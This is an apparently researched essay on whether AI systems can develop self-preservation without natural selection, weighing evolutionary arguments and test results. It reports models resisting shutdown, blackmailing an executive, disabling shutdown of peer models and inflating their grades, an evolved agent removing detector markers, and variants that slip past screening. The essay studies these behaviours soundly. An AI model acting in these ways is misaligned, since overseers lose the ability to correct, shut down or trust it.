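Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes this as selection among "cognitive patterns", the ways of processing information that produce a model's actions. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from a second model. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that earn reward. Its initial likelihood also matters, since training can't strengthen a pattern that never occurs.

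| | Natural selection | Gradient descent on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Inherited traits in a population | Nothing at any one moment | One network's attempts at a task |
| What carries over | Genes of the organisms that reproduce | The adjusted settings | Settings that make high-scoring actions likelier |
| What sets the criterion | Anything that affects survival and reproduction | An error measure that developers choose | A reward that developers choose |
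| Does anything reproduce or die? | Yes | No | No, attempts end but the network continues |

Now suppose that, halfway through some of its training tasks, the agent receives a message to stop. In 100 such attempts, it stops 90 times and scores 0 because the work is unfinished. In the other 10, it ignores the message, finishes and scores 1. Ignoring the message scores above the average of 0.1, so training makes the agent more likely to ignore it.

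The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that a simple kind of reinforcement learning, with small steps, follows an equation that biologists use for the spread of a type through a population. If q is the probability that the agent ignores the message, then on average:

change in q ∝ q × (1 − q) × (score for finishing − score for stopping)

Developers of large models use more complicated rules, but these depend on the difference in scores in a similar way. The pressure disappears if stopping earns as much as finishing, and q falls if ignoring the message loses points. If q is zero, it stays at zero. The equation contains no term for the developers' intentions, so people who meant only to reward completed work could end up with an agent that avoids interruption. This source of survival-like behaviour would be neither natural selection nor deliberate design, so M3 leaves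 it out.

The example assumes that the training tasks contain interruptions, that the agent can do something about them, and that nobody adjusted the score. Many tasks contain no interruptions. A model trained on those tasks could still learn a general habit of pushing past obstacles, but only experiments can show whether it would treat a person with an off switch as another obstacle.

### What models inherit from human writing

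A language model first learns to predict text. Developers give it trillions of words, and gradient descent improves its guesses about what comes next. Most of those words came from people, whose ancestors did struggle to survive.

In a story where a ship's captain overhears the crew planning to lock him in his cabin, he is more likely to bar the door or bargain with the mate than to hand over his keys. A model that gives the first two responses a higher probability predicts such stories better, so training favours settings that capture how frightened or ambitious people behave, even if nobody installs fear or ambition as a goal. If developers later connect the model to tools, it can produce actions instead of the next line of a story.

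LeCun and Zador say that AI systems never went through natural selection. This is true of the networks, but they learn from the writing of people, who did evolve that way, and may pick up a human drive to survive. Human writing also describes soldiers who obey, patients who accept death and clerks who train their replacements, and later training can make a model resemble these people more than those who fight to survive. Many stories also feature machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model that resists shutdown may have learned to do so partly from people's fears about AI.

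In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that models can mimic deceptive people but calls the result only the appearance of deception, just as he thinks a chatbot that professes undying love shows only the appearance of romantic feeling. He may well be right about what, if anything, is going on inside the models. But he also grants that the appearance can be worrying enough, and the case against M3 requires only the appearance, because M3 denies that an unevolved system would even *behave* as though it wanted to survive.

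### Is human evolution a good model of AI training?

Some people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), use evolution to argue that AI does pose a serious risk. Natural selection favoured passing on genes, yet it produced people who care about friendship, love and family and who use contraception. By analogy, training an AI to pursue the goals we want may produce one that cares about something else. If the analogy holds, it undermines the confidence in engineers that LeCun and Pinker rely on.

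*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this analogy but accepts some of the conclusions people draw from it. The most damaging objection is that evolution shapes genomes rather than individual brains, and a genome is more like a recipe for growing a brain in surroundings that can't be known in advance. It may be impossible to write a recipe that reliably produces an adult with a highly abstract goal. AI training, by contrast, adjusts the network itself. It would resemble human evolution if developers chose only a network's layout and learning rules and hoped that the right goals would follow, but no developer works that way.

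The essay also questions whether humans have strayed so far from what selection favoured. It argues that most people want a future with people like themselves in it, and that the drives that supposedly went astray also led to industrial civilisation and a population explosion. A reader replied that births are easy to count, and that humans have many more babies than chance would produce but many fewer than they could. Whether that counts as success depends on the standard used.

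A third objection is that the analogy is out of date. Researchers can now study trained networks directly, and even poor evidence from such studies outweighs a comparison with early humans. Similarly, someone estimating the losses in a war already under way would use reports from the front, not the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people.

The essay's author still accepts the modest claim that selecting things by some criterion can produce things whose goals differ from that criterion. Another reader pointed out that the underlying argument doesn't need evolution. Networks can achieve low error on the training examples in different ways, so low error doesn't determine what a network will do on other inputs. The toy network had to output 6 when given 2. The rules 3 × x, x + 4 and x² + 2 all do this, but when x is 10 they give 30, 14 and 102. More examples would rule out some of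 these rules, but there would always be others that fit the examples and give wrong answers elsewhere.

So the failure of the analogy helps LeCun and Pinker only a little. It removes one reason to think engineers will fail to build the systems they intend, but it isn't evidence that they will succeed.

### Hendrycks on competition between AI systems

After a model is trained, other people decide whether it spreads. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this wider process is natural selection and will favour selfish AI. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

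He thinks AI development meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Customers want different things, so there will be many different AI agents. New versions resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, or imitate a rival's. Some versions will spread more than others. He gives web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer lost users to Chrome as it fell behind, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Although browsers don't reproduce, later ones kept the features that worked and dropped those that didn't.

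The argument that selection makes AI selfish depends on competition. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will sometimes earn more. Other companies then copy the rival or lose business. Human oversight is under similar pressure, because after months without a mistake it looks like a waste of money. Hendrycks expects armed forces to face the same choice. He also expects agents to last longer if they persuade their overseers that an off switch is a liability, or if power grids and banks come to depend on them. Since software generations can be very short, he thinks this could happen fast.

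Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, whether intentionally or not. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless often is too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also describes an AI as selfish if it helps people build more capable but less understandable successors, because this reduces human control.

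This definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish AI, but less clear that such AI is dangerous. Mechanical looms also spread at the expense of weavers, yet they were easy to turn off. The alarming part of Hendrycks's conclusion is about agents that deceive, gather power and resist deactivation, so he needs to show that competition favours those traits in particular. The example of the lawbreaking agent partly supports this, since breaking the law undetected usually takes some deception.

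### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that these are a bare minimum, which dog breeding also meets. Even ruthless selection can produce gentleness if the selector wants it. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from mating.

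In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. Breeding differs from blind selection in who controls reproduction. An animal is domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and feral if it has escaped and chooses its own mates. House cats are somewhere in between. By this test AI is thoroughly domesticated, since OpenAI built GPT-5 and GPT-4 did not produce it by outcompeting other models in the wild.

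They add that AI development differs from typical biological evolution in other ways. Animals inherit traits mainly from their parents, whereas AI companies borrow freely from competitors. Evolution mostly proceeds by small random changes, but engineers can redesign a system from scratch because they have some idea of what a change will do.

Boudry and Friederich respond to the worry about markets by arguing that competition doesn't always reward danger. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, though critics had predicted that competition would lower its standards. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the argument, Boudry (2025) extends the point to rival states. A government might want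 killer robots, but not ones that would turn on it.

These examples show that the outcome depends on what buyers and regulators reward, but not that AI resembles aviation. A plane crash is obvious, investigators can usually find the cause, and the passengers who choose the airline bear much of the risk. An AI agent that quietly breaks rules may make money for its owner for years while other people bear the harm. Boudry and Friederich themselves also note that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand its workings less well. They answer the second point by observing that for most of history breeders changed crops and animals in the directions they wanted without knowing about genes. The results sometimes surprised breeders, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous.

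A model that understood how people were selecting it might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich find this objection nearly circular, because a model would have no reason to hide selfishness unless it was already selfish. That is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness in this way, but it is weaker if a tendency to resist shutdown comes from somewhere else, such as rewards for finishing tasks, training on human writing or reasoning about a task. Developers who removed every model that resisted openly would then keep any that resisted only when unobserved. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a disaster of this kind could happen and say only that natural selection wouldn't be the cause.

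Boudry points out that thousands of years of breeding have not fully removed the wild instincts of domesticated animals, which is why dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at the slaughterhouse. He presents AI as different because it has no wild ancestor. But a language model has something similar in the human behaviour it learned to predict before its developers trained it to be helpful.

### A worked example of copying

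Imagine a large number of AI variants in use at many companies. Half of them are hard to retire, perhaps because their users have grown attached to them or because other software depends on them. In each round of updates, companies make 1.2 copies of a hard-to-retire variant for every copy of an ordinary one. If s is the starting share of the hard-to-retire variants and r is their copying rate relative to the others, their share after t rounds is:

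share = s × r^t ÷ (s × r^t + 1 − s)

If the ratio of hard-to-retire to ordinary variants grows by a factor of r = 1.2 each round, it grows by a factor of about 6.2 over ten rounds, and the hard-to-retire share rises from 50% to about 86%. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the variants have no desires. Hendrycks expects competition to work this way.

Now suppose that developers test for the trait and remove 30% of the variants that have it in each round. The relative rate becomes 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, and after ten rounds the share has fallen to about 15%. This is the domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe. The two cases differ only in how well the developers screen. The trait spreads if they remove fewer than one in six of these variants per round and declines if they remove more, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.

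Developers can also retrain a variant instead of discarding it. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because it describes evolution without mentioning genes, separates the two effects:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here w is the number of copies a variant leaves, w̄ is the average number, z is the trait (1 for a hard-to-retire variant and 0 for an ordinary one), and Δz is how much the trait changes between a variant and its copies. Without screening, the first term adds about 4.5 percentage points to the share of hard-to-retire variants in the first round. If developers also retrain a tenth of the new hard-to-retire copies into ordinary ones, the second term subtracts about 5.5 points and the share falls slightly. Wolves evolved without this kind of intervention, since no one could edit their cubs before birth.

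In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. It withdrew the update within days and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users attached to the older model complained that the company brought it back for paying customers. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. GPT-4o's appeal to users kept it in service for another six months, but OpenAI still decided when to retire it.

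### Can a system have interests without descendants?

Beyond the dispute about markets, Boudry argues that today's models have no interests for deception to serve. A moth whose wings imitate a predator's eyes knows nothing about deception, but the imitation benefits its genes because moths with more convincing wings leave more offspring, who carry the same genes. Boudry thinks a system has nothing to gain from deception without differential replication, in which some variants leave more copies than others because of what they do. He writes that a deployed language model's "future propagation" does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

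The case of GPT-4o suggests that this is slightly too strong, since what a model says to its users can affect how long a company keeps it. But this feedback is weak, and people can overrule it. Boudry has a better case than Hendrycks on whether selection among finished models has already given them anything like an animal's drive to live.

Boudry's account of interests is less useful for predicting behaviour. The coffee robot has no descendants and no stake in evolution, but it can still work out that it must stay on to fetch the coffee. Boudry replies that animals have drives that they can't set aside and that hold in every situation, whereas a program has only narrow goals that depend on context and will sit idle forever if nobody gives it a task. A reader of his essay objected that agents now pursue goals over periods of about an hour, and that these periods are doubling roughly every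 seven months. Boudry's description fits a chatbot waiting for a question, but an agent halfway through a week's work isn't idle, and an interruption can keep it from finishing even if its goal disappears when the week ends.

### When programs really do evolve

Developers sometimes use evolution as a method. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, such as designs or short programs, and scores each one. It keeps the better ones, copies them with random changes, sometimes combines two of them, and repeats this for many generations. This meets all of Lewontin's conditions, though people still decide how candidates are scored.

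Researchers in digital evolution learned early that programs often evolve to meet a score in ways nobody intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of their accounts. In the 1990s, for example, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that moved quickly. Some grew very tall and fell over, and the scoring counted the fall as speed.

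In another of the stories, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The programs had evolved to respond to differences between the test environment and the main one, and they copied more slowly during the test. When Ofria made the two environments look alike, programs evolved that copied fast only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent in the main environment.

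These programs were far too simple to plan anything. Selection had favoured whatever got past the test, as it favours bacteria that withstand an antibiotic. But Ofria eventually succeeded, because he could see every program and try again after each failure.

Several current methods apply evolution to language models. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes examples such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve the instructions people give to a model, and AutoML-Zero, which evolves learning procedures from basic mathematical operations. Developers still control most of what happens in these methods.

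The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, goes further because the programs rewrite themselves. It keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks one, has it propose and make a change to its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. After 80 rounds, the success rate on one standard test had risen from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, and only the code around it evolved. The researchers ran the experiments in an isolated environment.

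In a side experiment, researchers tried to evolve an agent that would stop claiming to have used tools it hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that their detector relied on, although the instructions told it to leave them alone. Boudry and Friederich would call this domestication because people controlled every copy, but the researchers still didn't get the agent they wanted.

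### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn about evolvable AI, by which they mean AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without people directing it. Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this distinction is close to the one he and Friederich draw.

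Boudry and Friederich have always agreed that the second scenario would be dangerous. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, the two philosophers would expect them to evolve a drive for self-preservation and to resist being switched off. Such competition could start by accident or be set up deliberately. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, for example, has imagined an army that walls off a huge area of land and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes more of them. Boudry and Friederich don't think an AI capable of redesigning itself would necessarily end up in such a contest, since it could plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

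Müller and colleagues doubt that the breeder scenario is as safe as it sounds. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons, one of which is that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help things escape that control.

Suppose that, in the copying example, one in a hundred of the hard-to-retire variants also passes the developers' test undetected. These undetected variants make up only 0.5% of the population at the start, and screening holds back all the other hard-to-retire variants.

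| Rounds | Hard to retire and detectable | Hard to retire and undetected | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 14% | 5% | 81% |
| 20 | 2% | 27% | 71% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 70% | 30% |

For the first ten rounds, the developers would have good reason to think their screening was working. The numbers are based on the assumption that they never improve the test, whereas Ofria improved his twice.

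The other reason is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make a system better at deceiving people and evading control, whereas breeding sheep for thicker wool doesn't make them better at opening gates. This is probably the most serious weakness in the comparison with dogs. It doesn't depend on AI reaching human intelligence, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

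AI could also evolve much faster than animals do. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to bacteria, which can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. A language model might similarly predict what it needs to copy itself, then find code that provides it. Boudry and Friederich cite this kind of borrowing as a reason to think AI evolution is less Darwinian than biological evolution, but the borrowing may also make AI evolution more dangerous.

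Boudry replied in the same journal that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders have always judged dogs this way. That is true, but a rare failure in one dog injures at most a few people, while a company may run millions of copies of a model with the same flaw.

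Müller and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves. In a 2025 study, Xudong Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested, including some small enough to run on a personal computer, could set up a working copy of themselves. A 2026 study found that models could break into other computers through security flaws and copy themselves there. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. For evolution to follow, the copies would also have to differ in heritable ways and keep finding computers to run on for many generations while people tried to delete them.

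In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay cited the attack as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Escape alone doesn't start evolution, and this behavior suggests the influence of training for high scores more than competition among descendants.

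Boudry, like Müller and colleagues, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He still expects feral AI to be less than apocalyptic, because parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and viruses often become milder. However, a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, and this restraint would apply to AI only while it needed people to keep its computers running.

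Enforcing a ban would require a way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that nobody has turned the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem into something regulators can measure. They propose assessing both the model's abilities and the whole arrangement around it, including whether it can copy itself and pass on changes.

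## What have tests for self-preservation in AI systems found?

The motive claim is that only natural selection or deliberate design can make a system act as though it wanted to survive (M3). If that is true, a language model that nobody has told to stay on should let people switch it off, even when it is in the middle of a job or a newer model is about to replace it.

The other explanations predict resistance only in some conditions. A model that stays on only to finish its task, like the coffee robot, should stop resisting once the task is done. A model that imitates threatened characters from human writing should resist most when its situation resembles a story. A model with a survival drive should resist in all of these conditions, even when its task is done and its instructions are clear.

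Researchers have tested many models since 2025, nearly always in simulations where no real system goes offline. Several models resisted shutdown although nobody had told them to, which contradicts the prediction that they wouldn't. It is much harder to establish why.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran the best-known experiment in 2025. Across more than 100,000 trials, it gave 13 models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it avoided the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

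*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when their instructions didn't mention it. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that it should allow shutdown even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave this instruction priority over every other.

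Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a different result for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The difference is probably due to where the instruction was placed. Palisade also tested it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, and models obeyed it less often there.

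Later in 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind built a similar test to check whether unclear instructions were responsible. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them. The team counted any response except going straight ahead with the shutdown as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
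|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| That a shutdown might come and it must allow it | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown mattered more than the problems, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. The team also read what Gemini wrote while working. In a third of the failures in the first condition, this text raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the second condition, which had far fewer failures, the share was 89%.

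These results are strong evidence against a survival drive in those three models. The threat of replacement should have triggered such a drive, and the drive should have persisted after the models finished the maths problems. But unclear instructions explain only why the models put the task ahead of the shutdown, not why avoiding shutdown was useful to the task. Instrumental convergence explains this, and it would lead the coffee robot to behave in the same way.

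Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that this tells us much about resistance when a catastrophe is at stake. Palisade used one kind of task, in which nothing harmful could happen, and once the models had instructions about shutdown, the resistance came largely from Grok 4. Most of the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair answer to people who predict catastrophe, but M3 is a universal claim, so one model that resists shutdown against instructions is enough to refute it.

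Training that rewards finished work could also produce this pattern. When Palisade first published its results, it suggested that practice on maths and programming problems might reward models more for getting past obstacles than for following instructions. People outside the companies cannot easily check this, because they would have to train the same model with and without those rewards.

### Blackmail and learned roles

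In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email for a fictional company, and the messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic ran the test 100 times per model and counted how often the model threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate, 96%. According to The Decoder, Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta reached 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 79%.

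In the main version, the company's new plans also conflicted with a goal the model had been given, so blackmail could have been a way to protect that goal. In another version, the replacement would have the same goals and perform better, so there was no such conflict. VentureBeat reports that models still resorted to blackmail and that some reasoned that "self-preservation is critical". This is harder to explain as an attempt to protect the goal, since the replacement would have pursued it too.

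The scenario was highly artificial. Fortune (2025) points out that Anthropic had left Claude Opus 4 only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Anthropic's safety report on the model says that Claude generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself when they were available. An informal test by Wyatt Walls, which thezvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, linked the behaviour to a single line of the system prompt about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. If he is right, even the version without a conflict contained a hint. A defender of the motive claim can fairly say that the researchers had partly scripted the behaviour. But nobody had told the models to survive by any means, and companies that write their own prompts may include similar lines without noticing.

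Claude Opus 4's behaviour also depended on whether it thought the scenario was real. When Anthropic asked it to consider this first, the model chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was a test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model were merely playing along with an obvious fiction. However, the model's written conclusion may not reflect what caused its choice.

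A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated the cause. They considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to remove something the model had learned earlier from text, and they favour the second explanation. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so they think that in an unfamiliar situation, with tools and a dramatic plot, the model fell back on what it had learned to expect of an AI from its original training text. They suspect that science fiction in particular shaped this expectation.

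Their first piece of evidence is that, in a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Second, training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to resemble the test. Third, misbehaviour continued to decline during later reinforcement learning, when we would expect it to rise if rewards were causing it.

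Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of text more directly by training language models from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI. Models trained on more documents about misbehaving AI misbehaved more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The score also measures misbehaviour in general, not only self-preservation.

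These two studies are the best evidence about causes, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. They support the idea that models learn to resist from stories about machines that resist. This partly helps LeCun's case, since developers can change the training text. But it doesn't support M3, because no one added those stories to give the model a wish to survive.

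The evidence against rewards as a cause is narrower, because Kutasov and colleagues studied only Claude models and scenarios like the blackmail test. Palisade's maths test had no villain and hardly any plot, so rewards for finishing work could still explain the behaviour there.

### Simulated hunger

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) put models into a simulated world where they could starve, whereas shutdown was a single event in the tests described so far. It adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid, and ran each agent on one of eight language models. Moving used up energy, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions set out these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

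In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

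Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attack rate as a sign that its attacks had reflected a genuine survival instinct, but it is at least as good a sign that GPT-4o was following cues about what kind of story it was in. The paper also doesn't give the number of trials, though every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

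In a second test, agents were told to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps, and in one version they had to cross poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always set out for the treasure when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always set out for it, whether or not the path was poisoned.

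The models may have disobeyed because the poisoned route was unlikely to get them to the treasure, which is a simpler explanation than the apparent one, that they were trying to survive. On that route, even the three models that always obeyed got about half as far north on average as they did on the safe route, apparently because the poison killed them before they arrived. An agent that cared only about the treasure would have had little reason to walk into the poison.

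Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to habits that the models picked up from human writing. The two researchers probably helped bring those habits out by telling the agents in their instructions that they could "die" and asking them to describe their feelings.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an AI agent that managed a company's financial records under threat of being shut down, and reports that such pressure can lead models to take harmful actions. The researchers also looked inside the models and linked these actions to a "persona vector", a pattern in a network's internal activity that goes with a particular trait, in this case self-preservation. They think it could be used to detect and reduce the behaviour. Such a pattern doesn't by itself show that a model has a drive to preserve itself, because a model playing a frightened character would also need some internal representation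 of fear.

### Choosing between an old model and a new one

A model's answer to "Do you want to survive?" is poor evidence, because developers train models how to answer it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) instead tested whether models decided inconsistently when their role changed. Each model decided whether a company should replace its current AI system with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. The model made this decision once as the current system and once as the replacement, with the same scores both times.

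A consistent model should give the same advice in both roles. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing the old system, but installing the new one when playing the new one. They tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 models were above 40%. Models often brought up switching costs that nobody had mentioned when playing the old system, then dismissed those costs when playing the new one.

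Random answering is unlikely to explain the lower rates. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also argue against itself in both roles just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that this was extremely rare.

The models may also have been acting as advocates, arguing for whichever side they were given. To check this, the researchers asked the models to judge the same cases as outsiders. Answers in the role of the new system mostly agreed with the outsider's verdict, but in the most biased models, answers in the role of the old system did not. So the inconsistency came mainly from resisting replacement, not from overselling the replacement. This weakens the advocacy explanation but doesn't eliminate it, because a system about to lose its job is a more familiar character than a system applying for one.

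Instructions made a large difference here too. One Qwen model's rate fell from 77% to 32% when its instructions told it to accept replacement. The rate for its reasoning version, which works through a problem at length before answering, fell from 33% to 3%. The reasoning version's rate also fell to 20% when it was told only that this was an evaluation, while the other version's rate hardly changed. A low rate may therefore mean that a model has recognised the test. It may also mean that the model accepts replacement too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, but in a further test using real models' published scores, it agreed to be replaced even by weaker models.

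### Models that protect other models

In spring 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported tests of seven AI models at a fictional company, which Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Each model had to grade another model's work or look after its files, and doing this honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven sometimes protected the other model, for example by inflating its grades. None of the theories had clearly predicted this. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused to go on.

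A survival drive doesn't explain this, since the models' own existence wasn't at stake. The coffee robot's reasoning doesn't explain it either, because protecting the other model meant doing the assigned task badly. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. The possible explanations they list include role-play, patterns from training text, an overly broad concept of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Human writing is full of people who cover for colleagues, and the effect was stronger towards models that had been good partners, which slightly favors the first two explanations.

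The same experiments also measured self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when it was alone and in 31% when it had information about another model. A fixed drive to survive shouldn't depend so heavily on whether the model has that information.

Kahn also describes work that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on the earlier blackmail and sabotage results. It found that much of the behaviour came from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without such language, which companies' real prompts hardly ever contain. Song said that her team's prompts didn't contain such language either, so DeepMind's explanation doesn't cover her results.

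### Harari, Hinton and the will to survive

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said the previous four years had shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay published in Quanta Magazine that April, disputes this using the original records of two famous experiments.

Harari often tells how GPT-4 hired a person online to solve a visual puzzle for it and pretended to have poor eyesight. The records show that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and helped when it lost track. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to escape replacement, and concluded that such systems really don't want to be shut down. The matching records from the research group Apollo Research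 show that the researchers had ordered the model to achieve its goal at all costs and told it that "nothing else matters".

The essay is right about both experiments, and neither shows that a model acquired a will of its own. (Hinton told Quanta that he had based his remarks on a passage in Anthropic's report on Claude 4.) But the essay then concludes that we have no reason to fear AI systems resisting shutdown unless people tell them to resist. It doesn't discuss Palisade's experiment, in which Grok 4 resisted shutdown in most runs after being told to allow itself to be shut down.

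Hinton answered Quanta with the argument from instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people don't work like this, since someone sent for a cup of coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources. Like Gallow's example of the milk robot, this is a good objection to the most extreme predictions, but it applies less to a model that merely avoids one interruption.

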